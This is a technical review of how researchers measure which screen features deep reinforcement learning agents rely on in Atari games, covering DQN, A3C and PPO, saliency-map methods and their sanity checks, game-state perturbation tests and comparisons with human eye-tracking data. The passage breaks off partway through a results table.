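# Which input features deep reinforcement learning agents rely on, and how the learning algorithm shapes them

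## Deep reinforcement learning agents and what it means to rely on an input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the agent's decisions. The network usually takes in raw data, such as the pixels of a game screen, without being told what objects are on the screen or which ones matter. Much of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, because an emulator runs more than 50 of them through a common interface. An agent's score in a game shows how well it plays, but not which parts of the picture it relies on. For example, an agent that returns every ball in Pong may be following the ball or something else that happens to move with it.

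### Pong as a decision problem

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and the game's program controls the other. When one side misses the ball, the other scores a point, and the first side to reach 21 wins. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$ (for now, what is on the screen), picks an action $a_t$, such as moving the paddle up or down, and receives a reward $r_t$. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the change in the game score as the reward. In Pong, the reward is therefore +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on the remaining steps, which make up nearly all of the game. The move that decides a rally can come well before the reward.

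The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting on Atari, a point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A value function is an estimate of the return to come. $V(s)$ depends on the state alone, while the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ depends on the state and the action the agent takes first.

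The difference between $V$ and $Q$ matters for which features an agent relies on, because the ball's position can predict the score even when it has almost no bearing on what the agent should do. Suppose the ball has just left the agent's paddle at a steep angle and the opponent will probably not reach it. $V$ is high, but the Q-values of "up" and "down" are almost equal because the agent has plenty of time to undo either move. When the ball is a few pixels from the agent's edge, the two Q-values are far apart.

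### The standard input and network

An Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours. For most agents, preprocessing turns each frame gray, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent frames into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The stack is necessary because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The agent also chooses an action only every few frames and repeats it in between. With a skip of four frames, in a game that runs at 60 frames a second, the stack reaches back about a fifth of a second.

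The console's memory, which holds the true state of the game behind this picture, is only 1,024 bits long (Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018, *An Atari Model Zoo*). The input is much larger, so a fact such as the ball's height appears in it many times, in several pixels of each of four frames and often indirectly in the position of other objects. Two networks could use different parts of the input to find the ball's height and play equally well.

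Most experiments on Atari agents use the network that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 with its second paper on DQN, the algorithm described below. The network begins with three convolutional layers, whose filters measure 8×8, 4×4 and 3×3. A filter computes the same weighted sum at many positions, so one that responds to a ball-sized blob responds to it anywhere on the screen. The next layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from all positions, and the output layer follows. The 2013 network of Mnih and colleagues was smaller, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a hidden layer of 256 units, and a finding about one network may not apply to the other.

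An agent's representation of a state is the pattern of activity that the state produces in a hidden layer, usually the last one. In a plain network, a single linear layer computes the output from this last hidden layer. The last hidden layer must therefore contain, in some form, everything the output depends on, though it can also contain much that the output ignores.

### How the two families learn

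A value-based method learns Q-values and acts on the highest. DQN, short for deep Q-network, has one output per action, and its training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of the best course of action now should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The loss is the squared gap between the two sides:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

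Here $s'$ is the next state, $\theta$ is the network's current weights, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights that is updated only occasionally, so that the target does not shift with every update. If the network estimates the value of "up" as 0.30, no point is scored, and the highest Q-value in the next state is 0.50, then the target is 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, and the update moves the estimate towards it.

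*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. For each action, the network outputs $N$ numbers (quantiles), each representing an equal share of the probability. The agent still chooses actions by their mean. A rally that is equally likely to end in +1 or −1 has an average value of about zero, and so does a dull stretch when neither player is close to scoring. These two situations have the same target in DQN but different targets in QR-DQN, so QR-DQN trains its network to tell them apart. Dabney and colleagues reported a median Atari score 33% above that of C51, an earlier algorithm that also learned distributions.

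A policy-gradient method adjusts the action probabilities directly. Its usual objective, which training tries to raise, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where the policy $\pi$ depends on the weights $\theta$ and $\hat{A}(s,a)$ estimates the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$: how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average prospect in that state. A positive advantage makes the action likelier next time, a negative one less likely. The estimate of $V$ comes from a second output, and Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly named their algorithm asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. The actor is the policy and the critic is the value estimate. To get the advantage they add up the discounted rewards of the next few steps, add the critic's discounted value for the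 state reached, and subtract its value for the state at the start. If the critic expected 0.2 and the sum comes to 0.9, the advantage is 0.7. Subtracting $V$ leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and takes out much of its noise.

In A3C, several copies of the agent play at once and update shared weights, each at its own pace. A2C is the synchronous version, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it performed as well or better. Their algorithm, PPO, takes several training steps on the same batch of play. To keep these steps from changing the policy too much, PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (e.g. 0.8 to 1.2). On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best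 result gets 1, PPO scored 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the policy change, though the negative score was due to a single task.

The two formulas alone don't establish that value-based networks must encode whatever forecasts the score while policy-gradient networks encode only what separates one action from another. Mnih and colleagues let actor and critic share every layer except the outputs, so errors in the value estimate also shape the shared features. Schulman and colleagues did much the same in PPO's Atari runs, where the combined objective includes the critic's error, with a weight of 1, alongside the policy term. Only agents with a separate network for the actor come close to testing whether the two kinds of network differ in this way.

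### What else differs between the families

The loss is one of several differences between the usual versions of these algorithms.

| | DQN, QR-DQN | A2C, A3C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | random draws from a store of old play | fresh play, one use | fresh play, three passes |
| Exploration | a fixed share of random actions | random draws from the policy, plus a bonus for variety | as A2C |
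| Copies of the game | one | many in parallel | eight in parallel |
| Reach of the target | one step ahead | several steps ahead | several steps ahead |
| Outputs | one Q-value per action, or $N$ quantiles | action probabilities and $V$ | action probabilities and $V$ |

DQN stores its past play in a replay buffer. In the 2013 version, the buffer held the most recent million frames, and the algorithm drew 32 stored steps at random for every new one, so an average step was used in roughly 32 updates before newer play overwrote it. DQN is off-policy because it learns from what earlier versions of itself did. PPO on Atari collects 128 steps from each of eight games, goes over those 1,024 steps three times and then discards them. This is close to on-policy learning, which uses only the current policy's experience.

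The replay buffer affects which experiences the network trains on. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent whose best current action is to move left, so its next samples come mostly from the left-hand side. If the best action then switches to moving right, the next samples come mostly from the right. Replay mixes samples from both periods. *From Pixels to Actions*, from Google Research, reports that turning the buffer off caused a severe drop in DQN's performance. That drop is not evidence about which features the agent relies on, which have to be measured separately.

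Running several copies of the game in parallel has a similar effect to using a replay buffer, since at any moment the copies are in unrelated situations. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) presents the two as comparable ways to stabilize training. However, they may train the network on different images, because a buffer contains less skilled play from much earlier in training, while the parallel copies all play at the agent's current level.

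Exploration also changes which pictures the agent sees. The 2013 agent began by choosing every action at random, reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames, and kept it there. Its paddle therefore still strayed late in training, and the network had to value positions that a good player never reaches. A policy-gradient agent draws each action from its own probabilities, so it strays less as those probabilities concentrate on fewer actions. The entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, slows this concentration but does not guarantee any fixed amount of randomness.

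The network's outputs determine which errors are backpropagated into the hidden layers. DQN corrects the Q-value of the action the agent took, QR-DQN corrects $N$ quantile estimates for that action, and an actor-critic network receives corrections to both the policy and $V$. The number of steps of reward included in the target mainly affects how fast the agent learns. In one-step learning, a reward directly changes only the value of the action just before it, and the values of earlier actions change in later updates.

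Any of these could lead the same network to different features. The standard versions of DQN and PPO differ in several components at once, so if a study compares them and finds different features, the loss is only one possible cause. These components can be varied separately, though. Mnih and colleagues trained Q-learning in parallel games without a replay buffer, and the actor-critic algorithm ACER uses one. Researchers could change one component at a time, but this would take many more training runs.

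### Three senses of "uses a feature"

When researchers write that an agent uses the ball, they may mean that the network's output is sensitive to it, so that changing the ball's pixels changes the output. A saliency map measures this sensitivity by scoring each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. "Attention" in this literature usually means the share of saliency that falls on an object and is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

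They may also mean that the ball's position can be read from the hidden layer. A researcher can fit a simple model that predicts the ball's height from the layer's activity, or look for a single unit that tracks it. Petroski Such and colleagues found a unit that tracked the submarine in an agent trained to play Seaquest with Ape-X, a variant of DQN. The unit's activity followed the submarine across the screen, and the image patches that activated it most showed submarines. The unit clearly carried information about the submarine, but this doesn't establish how much the later layers used it.

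An agent relies on a feature, such as the ball, if it plays worse when someone alters that feature. A perturbation test checks this by changing the feature while the game runs and comparing the score with that of normal play. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attention measurements alone cannot establish that a policy makes functional use of a feature, so they pair their saliency measurements with tests of behaviour.

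It might seem that for something as central as Pong's ball the three must agree. A few invented cases show otherwise.

In an untrained network with random weights, the hidden layer probably still carries the ball's position, since random filters blur an image without erasing it. A fitted model could recover the position from that layer, but the agent does not rely on the ball, because it plays so badly that removing the ball barely lowers its score.

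Suppose a trained DQN agent has just hit a winning shot, and its Q-values for up, down and stay are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Deleting the ball during its outward flight lowers them to 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. The output has changed a lot, and a saliency map would highlight the ball, but "up" still has the highest value. If the order stays the same throughout the flight, the agent makes the same moves it would have made with the ball visible and still wins the point.

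A saliency map can also miss an input the agent relies on. Suppose that, as the ball returns and nears the agent's edge of the screen, a policy-gradient agent gives "up" a probability of 0.999. The slope of a probability this close to 1 is almost flat, so slightly changing the ball's pixels barely changes the probability, and a saliency map based on such changes shows almost nothing on the ball. Yet if the ball is deleted, the paddle misses. A map computed from the network's raw output, before its conversion into probabilities, might well show the ball. The four stacked frames can also hide the agent's reliance on the ball. If the ball is erased from one frame, the other three may still carry enough information to act on, so the dependence shows only when the ball is erased from all four.

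Reliance is arguably what people care about most, but the test for it can also mislead. In Pong, a perfect game has a margin of 21, and Schulman and colleagues measured average margins of 20.7 for PPO and 19.7 for A2C after 40 million frames. The paddle is several pixels tall, so an agent this good may still return a slightly displaced ball without losing a point. Large alterations can mislead for a different reason. If the experimenter hides the ball under a black square and the score collapses, the cause may be the missing ball or the square itself, which never appeared in training. Putting the same square on an empty part of the screen helps to tell the two apart.

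## Saliency maps of Atari agents and how far they can be trusted

Several methods estimate how much a pixel influences an agent's output, and they can give different maps for the same network and frame. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most experiments with saliency maps in this field used Atari games. Researchers have mostly interpreted the maps by eye, and only a few studies have checked those interpretations.

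### Gradients, blurring and relevance propagation

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient is the pair of weights. If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input has three times the saliency of the second, whatever values the inputs take. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the image, but a single backward pass computes it for every pixel.

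Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes in brightness, and the combination of changes with the largest effect may not resemble anything that could happen in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found gradient maps hard to interpret and proposed blurring small regions of the screen instead. Blurring the region around the ball in Pong, for example, makes the ball's position less certain. The map records how much each blur changes the agent's output.

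To blur the region around a pixel $(i,j)$, they mixed the current frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A$ of the same frame:

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is largest at $(i,j)$ and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The actor's saliency at that point is half the squared change in its outputs:

$$S_\pi(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I)-u(I')\rVert^2$$

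Here $u$ is the list of raw outputs, one per action, before the network turns them into probabilities. The critic's saliency is half the squared change in $V$. Greydanus and colleagues calculated a score for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame, and interpolated the rest.

In an example with invented numbers, a pixel of the ball has a brightness of 1.0, the same pixel in the blurred copy has 0.2, and the mask is 0.5 at that point. The pixel's new brightness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose that blurring the whole region changes the outputs for up, down and stay from (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) to (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). The changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, their squares add up to 0.80, and the saliency is half of that, 0.40. The probability of "up" drops from 0.73 to 0.48, so the agent would often act differently.

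Now suppose that blurring the score display lowers all three outputs by 0.5. The squared changes add up to 0.75, so the saliency is 0.375, almost as high as before. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs, so they don't change and the agent plays as it did. The formula therefore gives nearly the same saliency to a region that affects the agent's choice and one that doesn't.

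Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats a network's output as a quantity of "relevance", divides it among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats the division until it reaches the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists two rules for the bottom layers of Atari networks. The $w^2$-rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their squared weights, so a neuron with a relevance of 1 and incoming weights of 2 and 1 gives its inputs 0.8 and 0.2. The flat rule gives inputs equal shares, in this case 0.5 each. The total relevance is the same in every layer, so it is natural to add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object. Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method because its maps are sharper than gradient maps and need less computation than perturbing the image many times.

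### What the blurred maps showed

Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents on six games, for 40 million frames each. Unlike the standard network, which takes in a stack of four frames, theirs took in one frame at a time and had a recurrent layer (an LSTM) that carried information from earlier frames. The actor and critic shared all layers up to the outputs. The agents beat human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders but not in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro. To study the strong agents, the researchers made saliency videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and described the patterns they noticed.

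In Space Invaders, the actor's map first lit up on one particular alien. The agent then fired at it, and the critic's map lit up on the same alien shortly before the reward arrived. Without the maps, Greydanus and colleagues could not tell whether the agent was picking out targets or just spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. The critic's map showed little activity on the wall at first, then settled within 20 frames on the far left of the wall and stayed there for the next 70 frames.

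The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and did not highlight the ball. After the winning shot, it highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had overfit to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic.

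This seems too quick to me as an inference from the map alone, because they blurred only the current frame.

The recurrent layer still held the ball's earlier positions, so the network could have worked out the current one from those. In a separate test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the values in this memory by 1% and found that the Pong and Breakout policies were most sensitive to the change just before the ball reached the paddle. This is consistent with an agent that uses its memory to track the ball, though they caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Erasing the ball from many frames in a row would help distinguish the two explanations.

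To see how attention changes in training, they saved a copy of each agent every ten million frames and applied the method to frames from games played by fully trained agents. The early maps were diffuse. In Breakout, the actor's saliency gradually concentrated on the ball and paddle, while the critic's moved to the upper left corner, where the tunnel forms. Half-trained Space Invaders agents fired upwards without aiming, and their maps centred on the shield in front of the ship. Later the saliency moved to individual aliens and to the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps changed least, shifting slightly towards the ball. The regions most salient to the actor generally differed greatly from those most salient to the critic, even though the two shared nearly all of the network.

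The maps of the weak agents suggested reasons for their failures. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors, whose appearance changes as Pac-Man eats the dots, rather than the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then checked the rewards and found no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. The Frostbite agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen but not the platform it had to jump to next, and the Enduro agent's map highlighted distant mountains but not a nearby car. These diagnoses are plausible, but nobody tested them by, for example, moving the mountains and checking whether the agent drove differently.

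### An agent with a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew what the saliency map should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded the action that a strong expert agent rated best. They then trained one group of agents to imitate the expert on these frames, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. A control group was trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

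In all three games tested, the maps showed strong saliency on the hint pixels for agents with useful hints, but not for the control agents. The control agents' screens had hint pixels too, so a method that highlighted any bright or unusual pixels would have highlighted them in both groups.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) with plain video to 18 (58.1%) with saliency added. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look at the agents may account for some of the increase.

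Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. The case was also easy, because the hint pixels sat in a fixed place, away from the other objects, and gave the answer outright. Success here is good evidence that blurring can expose a strong dependence on a local cue, but much weaker evidence for a claim such as "the agent is aiming at the tunnel", which concerns a strategy and involves several objects.

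### Testing the claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers had tested claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three (7%) came with further experimental evidence. That evidence came from extra runs of the game for one claim and from altered games for the other two. For example, after saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, researchers put an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent did not eat it. Atrey and colleagues also found claims that no experiment could refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

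Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game rather than its pixels. Blurring a patch produces an image that the game could never draw, so the network may respond to it erratically. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of any object and let the game draw the screen as usual. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar and computed gradient maps, blurring maps and object maps. Object maps are made by masking one whole object at a time with the background colour.

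In Breakout, they tested the claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. They argued that if the tunnel itself makes that part of the wall salient, the saliency should move with it. They shifted the bricks sideways, and the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. The saliency evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

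The result rules out a general "tunnel detector" as an explanation of that map, but the map may still be faithful. The agent may have learned something that works only in certain parts of the screen, in which case a faithful map would also change with location. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) similarly object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that when such a hypothesis fails, either the map or the person's interpretation of it may be at fault.

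Amidar is a maze game where the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways: they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 steps.

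All four changes affected the reward, mostly because the agent died early, and the size of the effect varied. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its level in normal play. With the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for the blurring maps and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the gradient maps.

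The map correctly marked the score as important. Changing the score hurt the agent's performance, so the agent did rely on those digits. The map did not show which changes would do the most damage, or what the agent used the digits for.

In their last test, Atrey and colleagues examined the enemies in Amidar, which appeared more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency were weak at best. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer and farther away, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern they had seen by eye was essentially absent. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain its behaviour without other evidence.

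### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Another way to test a saliency method is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed this test, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

Huber and colleagues applied this check to DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game and five methods that perturb the input. One of the five, which they call Noise Sensitivity, is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, even though that layer turns the hidden representation into Q-values.

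Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Covering each region with black instead of blurring it made hardly any difference. Replacing the formula with one that uses only the Q-value of the chosen action made the maps much more dependent on the learned weights. They therefore blame the original formula, which adds up changes over all actions and so picks up general disturbance in the output.

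If blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, the outputs change by $W\Delta h$, where $W$ is the matrix of output weights. When the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero, the squared output changes summed over all actions are, on average, proportional to $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$. The map of a network with a random output layer therefore shows roughly how much each region changes the hidden layer. If the trained output layer also responds to most of those changes, the trained network's map will look much the same.

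Huber and colleagues ran the check on DQN, so it doesn't directly refute the A3C maps. However, the actor's maps use the same sum over actions and may have the same weakness. The critic has only one output, so its maps don't use this sum.

LRP has also had problems with this check. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), an LRP map of an image classifier still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The flat rule also divides relevance without using the weights of its own layer. To guard against this, Beylier and colleagues compute maps on a fixed set of frames throughout training, so that changes in the maps must come from changes in the network. They also repeat their main results with gradient and perturbation maps.

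The randomization check can be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depend on the images and the task, and that two gradient-based methods passed a modified version. Huber and colleagues found a similar problem with LIME, a method that divides the image into patches and gives each one a single score. On one of their three similarity measures, LIME's maps appeared almost unchanged after randomization, probably because the patch edges stay in the same places whatever the scores are.

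### The choice of action and the value of the state

A3C has separate outputs for the policy and the value, so researchers can make a saliency map for either. DQN outputs only Q-values, which mix the two. To separate them, Huber and colleagues measured the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions from that Q-value.

They then tested how well each map ranked the pixels. They started with an all-black or all-random screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map scored highest. If the map is right, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. The table compares two methods with a map of random scores, using the black starting screen.

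| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random map | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Occlusion blacks out a small square of the image and records how much the chosen action's Q-value drops. SARFA converts the Q-values into probabilities and measures how much the perturbation lowers the probability of the chosen action. It reduces the saliency if the perturbation also changes the relative probabilities of the other actions. In the invented example above, SARFA gives a saliency of 0.39 to the region with the ball and exactly 0 to the score display, because covering the display lowers all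 the Q-values equally and so does not change the probabilities.

In all four games, occlusion did better than SARFA on the Q-value and worse on the advantage, although versions of LIME beat both in Breakout. For example, in Ms. Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the displayed score as relevant, whereas maps from the other methods often did. The score helps to predict how much reward is still to come, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. Someone who used only an occlusion map might conclude that the score guides the agent's moves.

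The colour of the perturbation mattered just as much. When the test started from random pixels instead of a black screen, black occlusion scored 0.54 on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, worse than the random map's 0.85. Gray occlusion scored 2.98 from random pixels, but only 0.32 when the screen started black. Black is the background colour in Ms. Pac-Man, so a black square deletes an object, while a gray one adds something new to the screen. Neither colour is the correct choice in general. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what question they are asking before picking a method, and advise against adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable.

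*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates three kinds of influence a feature can have: on the agent's behaviour, on the outcomes the agent achieves and on the agent's predictions. It defines each using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

### When a map is enough

On its own, a saliency map can show that altering a region of a given frame in a specific way changes a specific output of a given network. If two agents with the same architecture get different maps from the same frames and the same method, their weights must differ. A map can also suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, such as that an agent uses the score display in Amidar.

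A claim that an agent relies on a feature has to be tested by changing that feature in the running game. To find out whether an agent aims at tunnels, for example, the experimenter has to move the tunnel and record where the agent sends the ball. Beylier and colleagues used both saliency maps and perturbation in Breakout. Their maps showed that agents trained with some algorithms attended to the bricks far more than others did, and they then recoloured the bricks.

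Tests that delete pixels according to a saliency map are less decisive, because they rely on many of the same assumptions as the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on medical images, warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and which output the experimenter measures.

A blank region of a saliency map can be as misleading as a bright one. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. Its memory and screen matched the reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the cannon, but the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number and the gradient can't pass through that step. After they replaced the step with a smooth approximation, the gradient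 fell entirely on the cannon. Because every part of the console is known, researchers can check an explanation of it against the true mechanism. Maier and colleagues have so far done this only for the console, not for a trained agent.

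## Agents' attention compared with human gaze

A saliency map is hard to check because there is no correct map to compare it with. One possible reference is where skilled players look. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) compared the maps of PPO agents with eye-tracking recordings and found that they matched better than chance. Their agents had an extra layer that weighted parts of the picture, so the result may not hold for the standard network. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied agents without such a layer and asked whether agents play better when their attention resembles human gaze.

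### The recordings and the agents

The human data in both studies come from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), for which Zhang, Walshe and colleagues recorded four people playing 20 games for a total of 117 hours. An eye tracker measured their gaze position 1,000 times a second, with an average error of less than 1% of the screen's size. The players were amateurs who knew the games. Each frame stayed on the screen until the player pressed a key, and holding the key down ran the game at 20 frames a second instead of the usual 60.

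People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed each recorded action would be a response to the screen about 17 frames earlier. The slower pace fixed this mismatch and also raised the scores. In Breakout, the players averaged 440 points in 15 minutes, against 32 for the human players in DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. The "expert" gaze in these comparisons therefore comes from people who had extra time to look around the screen.

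Agents make mistakes that these players rarely made and seldom reach the late stages of a game, so often no recording matches an agent's situation. Guo and colleagues instead trained a network to predict gaze from four consecutive frames. On recordings not used in training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

They used six games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. For each game, they took 100 frames of a trained PPO agent's play and made a predicted gaze map and a saliency map for each frame. They computed the saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and averaged them over five agents that differed only in random seed. The five agents' maps were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92.

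### Two measures of similarity

Let $P$ be the agent's saliency map and $Q$ the gaze map, each scaled so that its pixels add up to 1. The correlation coefficient is

$$CC(P,Q)=\frac{\sigma(P,Q)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_Q}$$

where $\sigma(P,Q)$ is the covariance of the two maps across pixels and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are their standard deviations. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 when the maps are unrelated. The second measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and grows as they differ:

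$$KL(P,Q)=\sum_{i,j}Q(i,j)\log\Big(\epsilon+\frac{Q(i,j)}{\epsilon+P(i,j)}\Big)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

An invented example shows how the two measures differ. A Breakout screen is divided into ball, paddle, bricks and score, and people split their gaze equally between the ball and the paddle. One agent spreads its saliency equally over the ball, paddle and bricks. Another puts 97% on the ball and 1% on each of the other three. Both agents have a CC of 0.58, but the KL is 0.41 for the first and 1.62 for the second, because the second almost ignores the paddle.

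Guo and colleagues wanted a measure like this because people can keep track of an object without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. So an agent that attends to something outside the player's gaze isn't necessarily wrong. KL still penalizes the extra attention a little, because saliency on the bricks leaves less for the ball and paddle.

### Similarity during training

Guo and colleagues saved the agents at ten points in training and compared their maps on the same frames. The maps' average CC with human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 at the end. After training, the maps were closer to human gaze than to two control maps, one of motion between frames and one of eye-catching features such as brightness and edges.

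A CC of 0.320 is still low, since one map accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The score may be below 1 partly because the gaze maps are sharper than the saliency maps. Zhang and colleagues blur each gaze position by one degree of visual angle, or two to three pixels of an 84 × 84 frame, while the blur used for the saliency maps is about twice as wide. With this difference, even an agent that attended only to the object people were looking at would score below 1.

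The starting value of 0.170 is odd, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the game. Guo and colleagues attribute it to untrained networks already responding to eye-catching features. But Zhang and colleagues found that a standard model of those features had almost no correlation with gaze in these six games (between −0.05 and 0.04). A simpler explanation may be that blurring a blank area changes nothing, and people don't look at blank areas.

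Similarity also rose with the score. The table gives the correlation between similarity and score across the ten checkpoints, first using predicted gaze and then using the two control maps instead. In a second analysis, shown in the last column, Guo and colleagues used frames from human play and real fixations (places where the eyes came to rest) and measured how many fixated pixels the agent's map also marked.

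| Game | Predicted gaze | Motion | Eye-catching features | Real fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 | 0.58 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 | −0.46 |
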